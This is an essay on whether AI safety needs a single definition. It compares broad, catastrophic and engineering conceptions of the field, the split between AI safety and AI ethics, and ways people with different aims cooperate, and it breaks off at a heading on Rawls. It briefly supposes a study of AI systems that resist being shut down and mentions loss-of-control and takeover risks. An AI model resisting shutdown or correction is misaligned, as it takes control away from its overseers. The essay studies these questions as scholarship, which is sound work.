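# Does AI safety need one definition of its goal? Shared aims, coordination and the case for a broad field

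## What the dispute is about

AI safety is a field of research, engineering and policy that deals with harm from artificial intelligence systems. Its members disagree about which harms belong to it. Some fear that future AI systems could kill everyone or take control away from people. Others want machines that work reliably, or want to stop companies and states from using AI to discriminate, defraud or gather power. The dispute is over whether members must agree on one definition of the field's goal before they can coordinate, or whether a loose label covering many motives is enough.

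Organisations face this question whenever they have to sort work by field. Suppose two teams want to present at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). One has tested hiring software and found that it ranks women's applications below equally good ones from men. The other has studied AI systems that resist being shut down. The organisers would have to decide whether the two studies belong to the same field.

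For the February 2027 meeting, AAAI (2026) offers a special track on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. Authors choose from 22 keywords, including "Corrigibility and Controllability". Corrigibility means roughly that a system accepts correction and shutdown. None of the 22 mentions fairness or discrimination. AAAI (2026) instead lists fairness as a keyword in a separate call, for a track on AI for social impact. The choice of track matters because AAAI has reviewers judge the special tracks by different criteria from the main one. Alignment reviewers ask whether a paper tackles a central problem in building safe and aligned systems, and whether it engages with earlier alignment research. Social-impact reviewers weigh the importance of the social problem, the authors' grasp of work outside computer science and the chance that the paper will change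 practice. The hiring team could still try the alignment track, since the call also mentions "fairly distributed societal risks", but unlike the shutdown team, it would have to argue that its paper belongs there.

Other organisers sort the same two studies differently. The 2027 call from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has a single subject area for fairness, safety and privacy. The call for papers in AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) groups fairness and bias with control, alignment and oversight. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds work in this area, describes AI safety in *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) as "a broad-ranging field" with technical and sociotechnical sides, where "sociotechnical" refers to the people and institutions around a system. But CIFAR emphasises the most advanced models,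 so it might not fund an audit of an ordinary CV-sorting program because of the type of system, rather than the kind of harm.

### How the label came to cover so much

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces early work on AI safety to worries, prominent from the mid-2000s, about how to keep hypothetical systems with general or superhuman intelligence beneficial. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with accidents in machine learning, such as harmful side effects or damage a system does while exploring its surroundings. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) credits that paper with setting the field's early technical agenda and quotes its stated subject, "unintended and harmful behavior" that arises from poor design. That description covers household robots as well as superintelligent systems. The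 older concern persisted, and the term "AI safety" has been used in both senses since.

A second community, AI ethics, formed in the same years around fairness, accountability, transparency and present social harms. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations were putting AI systems into practical use, and describes AI ethics as giving a central place to the experience of the communities that AI affects. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces the field to studies that documented discrimination by working systems in face analysis, health care and search. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that its two main conferences, AIES and FAccT (the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), both date from 2018. The hiring study is typical of this community's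 work. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the names AI safety and AI ethics but warns that people contest the terms and that the borders are fluid; some treat alignment as a third camp. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) argues for integrating the two communities through shared research programmes and venues.

In 2023 the difference became a public quarrel. Silva recalls two remarks from that year. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, when asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, said that other issues would not matter once everyone was extinct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *Rolling Stone* that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans at the top was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. That November, at the British government's AI safety summit,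 the first of its kind, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with a fake explicit photograph. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads her remark as a challenge to the summit's focus on existential risk.

Governments have written safety into official documents without settling what it means. Wang compares two American texts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination as a safety issue. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, was mainly about AI models that might cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. A developer could satisfy either text and fail the other. In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave the new AI Safety Institute a remit that ran from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. In February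 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its focus, according to the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a reference work for governments, by contrast, covers malicious use, malfunctions and risks to society as a whole.

### Five things that people may or may not share

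When someone complains that the field lacks agreement, the complaint could be about any of five things.

- A definition of safety is a rule for deciding which work counts as AI safety.
- An ultimate goal is the state of the world that a person finally wants, such as the survival of humanity or equal treatment for everyone.
- A motivation is whatever moves the person to do the work: fear, anger at an injustice, professional pride, a salary.
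- Methods and standards are ways of testing a system, and rules about what evidence is good enough.
- A specific demand is a rule or action that somebody should adopt, for instance a law that makes companies admit outside auditors before they release a product. Where people back it for different reasons, it is a shared demand.

Two teams can easily share a method and support the same policy without sharing a goal. The hiring team might replace a man's name with a woman's on an application and record whether the ranking changes. The shutdown team might reword the shutdown order and record whether the system complies. Both run a system many times on inputs that differ in one respect, so they could usefully criticise each other's statistics. Both might also support the law on outside auditors.

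People can also share an ultimate goal but disagree about how to reach it. Of two people who want to prevent extinction, one may want to halt the building of more powerful AI systems, while the other may want a careful company to build them first. A common definition settles little by itself, because people who agree that safety means less harm can still disagree about which harms to spend money on.

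Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a related distinction between three ways to bring AI safety and AI ethics closer, which are connecting the communities, reconciling their moral and political outlooks, and finding research problems that both need to solve. They argue only for finding joint problems. They think reconciling the outlooks may not be feasible, and may not even be desirable, because separate lines of inquiry can produce findings that a forced synthesis would dilute.

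### What coordination involves

Coordination, too, is several activities under one word, and they need not all require the same agreement.

One is dividing work, so that groups do not duplicate each other's efforts and no important problem is neglected. This does not require a definition of the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, a page for applicants to a funding call on systems of many interacting AI agents, rules out "single-agent safety", which includes the alignment and oversight of individual agents. The shutdown study would not qualify for this funding if it looked at one agent at a time. Yet the foundation plainly regards such work as safety work. It gives several reasons for its exclusions, including that work on some of the topics is already under way through other channels. Applicants need a clear description of the call, which the foundation can write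 without settling what AI safety is.

Pooling resources means sharing money, computing power, reviewers and conference places. This requires more agreement about the goal, since contributors will want to know what they are supporting. A donor who gives to "AI safety" to prevent extinction may object if the grant goes to the hiring study. It is debatable whether the remedy is a common definition or just a better label on the fund.

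Setting common standards means agreeing on tests, reporting forms or limits that everyone applies in the same way. The standard's wording has to be exact enough that two auditors count the same event as a failure, even if they disagree about why failures matter.

Safety researchers also speak to outsiders, such as legislators, journalists and the public. A minister who asks for "a safety expert" will hear different advice from the hiring team and the shutdown team, and may not know that the two teams use "safety" differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stress that the borders of a discipline affect what researchers must read, whom they collaborate with, how they judge each other's papers and which of them the public treats as experts. A vague label seems most likely to cause trouble with outsiders, because they cannot correct for the ambiguity as insiders can.

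### Breadth and unity

Two questions underlie most of the arguments, and answering one doesn't settle the other. The first is breadth, meaning how many kinds of harm the field covers. The second is unity, meaning whether everyone in the field accepts one definition of its goal.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini name three definitions that people in the field use, openly or by habit. Under the Safety Conception, work is AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future AI systems. Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, distinguished by methods such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

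Both studies count as AI safety under the Safety Conception. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the shutdown study counts because it offers a lesson about more powerful future systems, while the hiring study is marginal or excluded. Under the Engineering Conception, either study can count if the team worked as safety engineers do, but a philosopher's essay on why a machine might resist shutdown would not.

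A definition can also limit the causes of harm it covers while including many kinds of harm. Lin and colleagues want "safety" to cover unintended harm and "security" to cover deliberate attacks. People often classify such proposals as narrow, and this one does exclude the criminal who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code. But it covers both bias and threats to human existence, so both studies would count as safety research.

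Some writers prefer to keep several definitions. Wang describes AI safety as a boundary object, something that several groups use together but each understands in its own way. Wang's example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, whose idea of safety includes civil rights, disruption to jobs and biosecurity because communities with different ideas of safety all shaped the text. Wang sees the lack of a fixed meaning as politically useful because it keeps open the question of whose safety is at stake.

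A field could also be narrow without having a common definition. The safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish come close to this. Silva observes that their names and structures differ, but they converge on weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Most set no trigger for discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover it.

| | One definition for everyone | Several definitions side by side |
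|---|---|---|
| Few kinds of harm | Catastrophic Conception | Most company frameworks, as Silva describes them |
| Many kinds of harm | Safety Conception; Engineering Conception (engineering methods only); the definition of Lin and colleagues (unintended harm only) | Boundary object, as Wang describes it |

One can therefore argue for a broad field without arguing against a single definition. Someone who shows that biased hiring software ruins careers has given a reason to include it under a broad label, one that covers many kinds of harm and many reasons for caring about them. That reason has no bearing on whether everyone under the label must accept the same definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want both a broad field and a single definition that makes it broad. Pluralism about aims is the separate claim that a field can do its work while its members have different ultimate goals and no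 single definition binds them. Evidence that people cooperate across such differences would support pluralism but would not settle how broad the field should be, since a few groups that care only about extinction could cooperate in the same way.

Even a very broad definition excludes some work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that theirs leaves out work with a purpose other than reducing harm, including much research on power and legitimacy, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on transparency as a value in itself. Their definition includes a hiring study that aims to reduce discrimination, but it may well exclude a companion paper by the same team that asks what right an employer has to let software judge people at all. A field that keeps several definitions avoids drawing this boundary, but it also has no agreed basis for excluding anything.

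## Arguments for a single definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the whole field to adopt the Safety Conception, and they defend it by asking what a definition of AI safety is for. Their method, which they call conceptual engineering, is to work out what people need a concept to do, then propose the version that would do it best, even if that version departs from ordinary usage. Philosophers also call this ameliorative inquiry when the need is practical. It is common in feminist philosophy, where writers have looked for accounts of gender that would help to free people.

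Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that people in the field profess one concept and use another, so ordinary usage would not settle the matter anyway. They suggest that many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but that in practice researchers often treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. They quote Wikipedia's article on AI safety as describing the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adding that it is "particularly concerned with existential risks". They also quote a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which defines safety research in machine learning with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". These quotations show that the gap exists, but not how common it is.

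They think the definition should explain why typical research programmes in AI safety belong to one field, and that using it should help to reduce the harm AI systems cause. They claim only that a concept influences which research people put first and which experts they consult, not that it hurts anyone directly.

The first purpose is hard to meet because the work is varied. One researcher argues about whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power. Another writes software that detects unusual inputs to a model. The Safety Conception connects them because both researchers are trying to prevent harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the Catastrophic Conception does worse because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and the central questions of that work have no deep link to catastrophe. The text a language model learned from leads it to produce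 both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb. A definition that put these two outputs in different fields would hide their common cause. The Engineering Conception would exclude the argument about power-seeking.

Different fields can use the same method, however. Archaeologists date bones by measuring radioactive carbon, and climate scientists use the same measurements for other purposes. A defender of the Catastrophic Conception could reply that hate speech and bomb instructions belong to two fields that rely on one technique.

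### Three imagined communities

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The broad community ranks projects by how much harm of any kind they are expected to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. The catastrophe community works the same way but counts only catastrophic harm from future systems. The engineering community considers every harm but accepts only projects that use engineering methods, and governments consult only engineers.

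They expect the broad community to prevent the most harm. The catastrophe community would give the hiring study lower priority whatever its merits, and the hiring team would be absent when ministers discussed AI safety. The catastrophe community would probably also lose ideas, since people who study how AI affects institutions may have useful ones about catastrophic risks.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that researchers can test existing systems and check each other's results, but that in the catastrophe community such a study counts only with the extra premise that its findings will carry over to more powerful systems. Two teams could run nearly the same experiment, and only the team that already believed in the catastrophic focus would add the premise and be admitted. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping. They argue that the engineering community would neglect theoretical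 and sociotechnical work, including work on AI systems that pursue goals on their own, for which they see no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

Several recommendations follow. Conferences should publish research on social harms alongside research on catastrophic harms, and researchers should create new conferences if existing ones cannot do this. AAAI would presumably put the hiring team and the shutdown team in one track. People who study toxic language should follow mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its inner workings. People who study deception by AI should draw on research into misinformation. Funders should be open to work that never mentions catastrophe, and AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

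A definition of the field is not enough to decide whether a company should merge its teams. That depends on how much the teams lose by working apart and how much they gain from specialising. A hospital, for example, can keep its heart surgeons and cancer specialists in different departments although both exist to make patients well.

### Weak points in the comparison

The broad community comes out ahead partly because of how it is described. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it ranks projects by expected harm reduction, and then judge all three communities by how much harm they reduce. The best choice from a full list is at least as good as the best choice from part of it, so if the broad community ranks correctly, it must do at least as well as the other two.

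But the Safety Conception only determines which work counts as AI safety. A community could adopt it and still choose projects by fashion or by the tastes of its donors. For example, in their survey in *Artificial Intelligence*, D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini (2025) define AI safety as a field "focused on mitigating the harms caused by AI systems". They cover giving AI human values and ethical principles, supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors, interpretability and corrigibility. They chose topics to which philosophers can contribute most, so the list isn't a ranking by importance. Still, most of these topics would fit in AAAI's alignment track, which suggests that a writer can accept the broad definition without changing the usual agenda much.

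Ranking projects correctly is also difficult. A reviewer can count the women a hiring program rejects, but has to guess how far a finding about today's chatbots will apply to future systems. Someone who reviews only one kind of project may learn to judge it well, so a restricted list with good judgements could prevent more harm than a full list with poor ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence about how well reviewers compare different kinds of project.

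The comparison also considers each community in isolation. If the catastrophe community rejected the hiring study, the AI ethics community might fund it, so the total harm prevented would depend on both. This objection is weaker for advice to governments, because a minister who invites only "safety experts" will not hear from the AI ethics community.

A deeper difficulty is that harms have no common unit. To rank anything, the broad community has to decide how a lost job compares with a lost life, and how much people who may live in the future count relative to people alive today. The Safety Conception doesn't provide these weights. Two reviewers could accept it, agree on every fact about the two studies and still rank them in opposite orders, because only one gives great weight to future generations. Under some weights, the broad community would fund exactly what the catastrophe community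 funds. Adopting the definition would still be useful because reviewers would have to defend their weights openly, whereas now they can dismiss a paper by saying that it isn't safety research.

People who fear extinction may worry that the broad community would neglect that risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophic harm would lose only its automatic priority. The broad community would still put this work first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, and if it didn't, a community that always put it first would be less safe. They suspect that it does not prevent more harm, but they give no estimate, and much of the practical dispute depends on whether they are right. Someone who thinks that AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone can accept their definition and reasoning and still conclude that preventing catastrophe should come first.

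Their answer also assumes that projects succeed on merit. Yet they observe that researchers find technical work easier to do and to assess when the systems already exist. Reviewers who like results they can check may therefore favour work on present systems even where future ones matter more, and a broad field could drift that way without anyone deciding that it should.

Besides work on legitimacy and justice, Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much work on human flourishing from AI safety. For example, a project on how technology could make new forms of political representation possible is not safety research, because it aims at a benefit. They also note that safety research assumes that a given outcome is harmful and that somebody with enough information could measure it. Work that challenges either assumption, such as the debate over whether anyone can measure fairness, often falls outside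 the field. This is awkward for the broad community, which needs that kind of work to decide what counts as harm and how much. They do allow one project to belong to several fields, so researchers in different fields can still stay in contact.

### Habli's case for a shared understanding

Ibrahim Habli, who works on safety-critical systems at the University of York, predicts in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) that "swift and sustained progress is unlikely" unless people share an understanding of what it means for the use of AI to be safe. The paper defines AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

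The definition includes the word "unacceptable" because complex technologies are rarely free of all risk. Engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. Habli accepts that calculation but argues that whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who bears it and what else is at stake. The people affected, or representatives they trust, should therefore take part in the decision.

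The word "use" makes safety a property of a whole system in its setting. A program that helps diagnose patients may be safe in a clinic where doctors have time to catch its errors, but unsafe in one that relies on it to make up for missing staff. Since nobody can be certain that a system is safe enough, Habli recommends safety cases, which are structured arguments with their evidence and assumptions set out so that others can challenge them.

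Habli observes that the usual answer to what makes AI safe is "it depends", but engineers and regulators need something more concrete because they cannot test a product against an unwritten requirement. The difficulty is worst with general-purpose models, whose developers often avoid stating a purpose. The companies that deploy these models rarely have enough access to the models and their training data to estimate how likely a harm is. Habli also fears that established safety concepts will be overlooked while some people play down real dangers and others fixate on existential threats.

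These are good reasons for an auditor and a developer to agree on terms before an assessment. They give weaker support to the prediction about progress, since Habli describes no field that stalled for lack of a definition or sped up once it had one. Habli's proposal also defines the condition of a system in use, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini's defines a field of research. An auditor who must pass or fail the hiring software needs to know how much risk is too much, but doesn't need to know whether such audits belong to AI safety.

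Even a shared definition can leave the scope of the field open. Habli's paper defines AI safety identically in its March 2024 and 2025 versions, but its discussion of scope changed. In the 2024 version, Habli wrote that AI safety must be "both expansive and specific" and should consider harms ranging from social bias to physical accidents. The 2025 version omits those words. In it, Habli calls harms such as discrimination and misinformation significant "regardless of whether they fall within the scope of AI safety", and asks safety engineers to take account of them where they are causally relevant. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm.

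### The case for a narrow definition

Several writers who defend a narrow definition want preventing human extinction to have its own name, but do not insist that the name be "AI safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, said in an interview for *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI systems lend fairly are different projects. He added that it is usually wiser "to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, told Albergotti that people should simply be more precise about their concerns.

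"AI existential safety" was the name that caught on. David Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, recalls that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 and broadened it to cover things like self-driving cars, to make their concern respectable. They later popularised "existential safety" to undo the dilution. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a podcast interview, the mathematician Andrew Critch describes the resulting confusion, in which people who used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing extinction ended up insisting that keeping self-driving cars from crashing was not really AI safety.

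Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject a separate discipline for existential risk under any name. Part of their case loses its force against this proposal, because if "AI safety" stays broad and existential safety is one specialism inside it, the hiring team can still publish as safety researchers and advise ministers. They can still argue from continuity that specialists in extinction would miss what they have in common with everyone else.

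#### Neglected work

Ordinary incentives do little to prevent extinction, which is one reason to give extinction risk its own field. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes an earlier analysis that calls this risk a market failure, because a person who pays to reduce it gets no perceptible benefit. By contrast, companies have a reason to make their products reliable, since unreliable ones are hard to sell.

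In a post from the same year, Critch scored ten existing research areas by how much they would help existential safety and how neglected they were, meaning how far technical progress lagged behind what was needed. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. Six of the ten areas appear below.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 | 3/10 |
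| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Agent foundations (theory of intelligent agents) | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6/10 | 3/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8/10 | 7/10 |

By these scores, a funder who cared only about extinction should prefer fairness research to preference learning, which many people consider core safety work. Critch reasons that governments rarely demand what looks technically impossible, and companies can resist a demand by saying that nobody knows how to meet it. Fairness researchers have weakened that excuse by building methods that work, and so have made governing AI more normal. This effect may be small, but the example shows that a narrow goal does not require a narrow choice of topics. Anyone who expects the Catastrophic Conception to exclude the hiring study must also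 show that such studies do not help prevent catastrophe.

#### Clear priorities

A narrow goal should also make it easier to decide what to do first. Critch and Krueger chose to write about extinction rather than other global catastrophes because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a web page that accompanies a book written with Yudkowsky, Soares argues that measures against deepfakes, or even against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, are quite different from what it would take to stop companies building superintelligence. Soares grants that the measures overlap somewhat, but argues that the world is very unlikely to arrive at an adequate response to superintelligence by working on something else.

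Albergotti compares AI with the workplace. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm, and it would do this less well if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. The comparison supports dividing work among agencies. It is less useful for defining a research field, where nobody has to do everything the label covers.

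The target is also less fixed than it first appears. Critch and Krueger wrote about extinction. In the post with the scores, Critch also counts any risk whose moral significance is comparable to extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers any catastrophe that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential". If a dictator used AI to rule the whole world for ever but kept everyone alive, that would not be extinction, but it would almost certainly meet the Institute's definition. Whether it met Critch's would depend on how bad one thinks permanent tyranny is. Narrowing the field therefore reduces the problem of weighing harms but does not remove it.

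#### Accountability

A narrow definition can also hold researchers to account. Under the Future of Life Institute's definition, work on keeping autonomous vehicles from colliding or keeping predictions of reoffending free of racial discrimination does not automatically count as existential safety research, and neither does work that makes AI generally more competent. Such work counts only as part of "a coherent plan" for generalising the results and applying them to existential risk. Researchers who work on collisions would have to explain how their method could help with a system that threatens humanity, and a reviewer could then look for flaws in the explanation.

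This is the same extra premise that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe as gatekeeping. They concede that its plausibility varies from case to case, which seems a good reason to make researchers state it. Critch and Krueger give another reason. A technique that works on today's systems but fails on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security, so somebody needs to ask which techniques will generalise. Gatekeeping is also a real danger if reviewers reward authors for including a familiar paragraph about future systems without examining its claims.

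Reviewers can hold researchers to account for their plans more easily than for their results. An auditor can compare how many qualified women a hiring program rejects before and after a repair, but no one can count the extinctions that a research programme prevented. The nearest substitute is evidence that a particular system is safe, and the record of producing such evidence is poor. Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, complains that when companies call a model "aligned", they mean that it seems aligned to them, and they cannot prove it.

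#### Replies to the narrow view

Critics have objected to the focus on extinction for several reasons, one of which is urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responded to a public statement on extinction risk signed by AI industry leaders. It argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic, the threat of nuclear war and climate change were already pressing. The strength of this argument depends on how soon dangerous AI may arrive. Krueger thinks that AI with some chance of ending humanity may be only a few years away, and anyone who agrees can use the same test of urgency to argue that extinction risk should be a priority.

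*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) takes up a distinction between decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by AI, and accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until society collapses. It argues that falling shared prosperity and unequal access to AI could increase polarisation and end in catastrophe, so a field that looks only for sudden disasters may miss how one actually happens. This argument supports studying more causes of catastrophe, but it still values the work only for its bearing on catastrophe, so it does not justify work on social harms that stay contained. The paper also argues that people forecast long-term risks badly, so the field cannot be based on such forecasts alone.

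Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that work on safe algorithms always used a broad definition, and that the people changing it are the ones who want it narrower. Albergotti reports instead that a small group used the term for catastrophic risks for most of the previous decade. Nelson's account gets some support from a review of peer-reviewed AI safety papers up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction of them dealt explicitly with extinction, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. A defender of the narrow definition could cite the same finding as evidence that researchers have neglected extinction risk.

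Critch would keep both terms, using "existential safety" for the narrow project and "AI safety" as a broadly agreeable principle around which people can form alliances. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch warns people who fear extinction against getting angry with colleagues who worry about unfair loans. On this account, both groups face a habit in computer science of describing only the benefits of new research, and they will change it more easily together.

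## Arguments that people with different aims can work together

Critch's advice to keep "AI safety" as a principle for alliances assumes that people with different aims can work together. Scholars in law, sociology and political philosophy have explained how they might. Their explanations differ mainly in how much the partners must have in common.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on the deeper reason

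Judges have to decide cases without first settling what justice is. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how they agree on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it, leaving out any larger theory that the case doesn't require. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks these incompletely theorized agreements contribute to social stability and let people who differ show each other respect.

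Suppose a factory fires a woman because she told inspectors about a faulty machine. One judge thinks the law should produce the best consequences overall, another thinks it should protect individual rights, and a third thinks it should follow tradition. All three could sign a judgment in her favour based on a modest reason they share, that employers may not punish workers for reporting dangers.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who work on AI policy, applied the idea to AI in 2021. They worried that the split between researchers who study present harms and those who study longer-term ones might lead policymakers to see the community as a set of competing interest groups. They set two conditions for an incompletely theorized agreement. The underlying disagreement must look hard to resolve in the time available, and both sides must urgently need to deal with the same practical problem. They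 admit that others may dispute whether AI policy meets these conditions.

Stix and Maas propose one use in setting norms for publishing AI research. For example, a laboratory might want to release a model that writes persuasive text. A researcher who studies present harms expects fraud and disinformation. A colleague who studies long-term risk expects that laboratories which release everything will one day release something far more dangerous. Both can support a rule that the laboratory must study possible misuse first and hold the model back if the study finds serious problems. They have to agree on what the study covers and who reads it, but not on which misuse would be worst. Stix and Maas see similar opportunities for cooperation on military AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities steer what citizens believe.

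Stix and Maas also appeal to history. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and set common standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept close agreement on concrete policy goals, and so prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think they missed a chance to shape policy as a result. Three selected cases cannot show that unity caused the different outcomes. The missile case fits their proposal best, because the scientists agreed specifically on policy.

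Stix and Maas describe three ways in which such agreements fail. An agreement can be brittle because nobody has worked out its limits, so it may collapse suddenly when the technology changes. It can also come too early. If both sides settle on one policy, they may end a discussion that would have led them to prefer a better one. The partners may also agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", which leaves them with no policy and ends discussion of their differences. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements to be about something specific, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

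Vague agreements do have uses elsewhere. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that people who disagree deeply can write a constitution because they accept phrases like "freedom of speech" without settling what those phrases mean. But a constitution usually comes with courts that decide how its phrases apply, and no court does this for the voluntary principles on responsible AI that companies sign.

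The partners therefore need to share the wording of a rule, a modest reason for it and a belief that it will work. If the researcher who worries about long-term risk thinks that misuse studies only teach companies to write reassuring reports, the two researchers won't reach an agreement, however close their aims are. This kind of agreement also doesn't help much in dividing a fixed budget, because any money given to the hiring team is unavailable to the shutdown team.

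### What the museum's partners shared

People can also cooperate by using the same things for different purposes. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1907 to 1939. Annie Alexander founded the museum and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell to direct it. Its work depended on several groups that wanted different things from it.

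| Participant | What they wanted | What they supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Grinnell | Evidence for a theory of how changing environments drive natural selection | Research problems and strict methods |
| Alexander | A record of California's wildlife before it disappeared | Money, daily management and over 20,000 specimens |
| Amateur collectors | A part in science and recognition for conservation | Specimens and field notes |
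| Trappers | Money, hunting information or an animal they could eat | Animals that were rare or hard to catch |
| University administrators | Prestige and funding | A place on campus |

A dead bobcat could be a sale to the trapper, a piece of vanishing California to Alexander and a data point to Grinnell. Star and Griesemer call such a thing a boundary object, meaning that it is flexible enough to suit each group's needs but constant enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing.

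They distinguish four types of boundary object. A repository is an ordered collection, such as the museum, from which each group takes what it needs. An ideal type is a simplified description, of a species for example, that doesn't exactly match any single animal. Objects with coincident boundaries have the same outline but different contents. Everyone agreed on California's borders, but a collector's map showed trails and campsites while a biologist's showed ecological zones. With standardised forms, people in different places record the same facts in the same way.

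The objects would have been of little use to Grinnell without common methods. He had to know where, when and in what habitat a collector had caught each animal. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label is "just dead meat". Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to stop trappers hitting animals on the head, which broke the skulls, and that the extra care the museum demanded in skinning annoyed them. The museum could use the trappers' animals whether or not they cared about evolution, as long as the skulls were intact.

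Star and Griesemer conclude that cooperation doesn't require consensus. They also reject "a simple pluralism" in which everybody carries on in their own way. The museum's partners had to share the specimens, the rules for collecting and recording, and terms of exchange that made taking part worthwhile, but they could disagree about everything else.

The museum was a favourable case, though. Grinnell, Alexander and the collectors all wanted a record of California's wildlife, so their aims overlapped from the start. Alexander could hire and fire the staff, which made standards easier to enforce than they would be among rival institutions. Star and Griesemer acknowledge that they say more about the director and the patron than about the collectors and other participants. They also studied a single successful museum, without comparing it to a similar one that failed.

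A form for reporting AI failures could work in the same way. The hiring team and the shutdown team would each record the system's version, the exact input, the output and any changes they made between runs. The hiring team would search the records for discrimination, and the shutdown team would search them for disobedience. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, proposes a similar confidential database of near misses, modelled on aviation's, with a shared scheme for classifying causes.

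This idea is stricter than Wang's, which treats the word "safety" in President Biden's executive order as a boundary object. The word is flexible, but it doesn't make two agencies record the same event in the same way. A word alone may instead produce what Critch calls a conflationary alliance, whose members don't notice that they mean different things by it.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to build shared objects for AI. In November 2024, more than 45 specialists from companies, universities, government and civil society met in San Francisco, with a 40-page background paper that a smaller group had written over six weeks. They produced a research agenda, a map of tools for making openly available AI models safer, and a map of filters for harmful content. Someone who wants to block hate speech and someone who wants to block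 instructions for weapons could both use the maps.

The project also faced a lack of common methods. François and colleagues found that people in "trust and safety", who protect the users of online platforms, and people in "responsible AI" use different terms and different lists of harms, which keeps them from sharing tools. Developers also duplicate each other's tools or build ones that don't work together. The participants already favoured openness, so their cooperation is only modest evidence that groups with opposed views can work together.

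### Rawls's overlapping consensus

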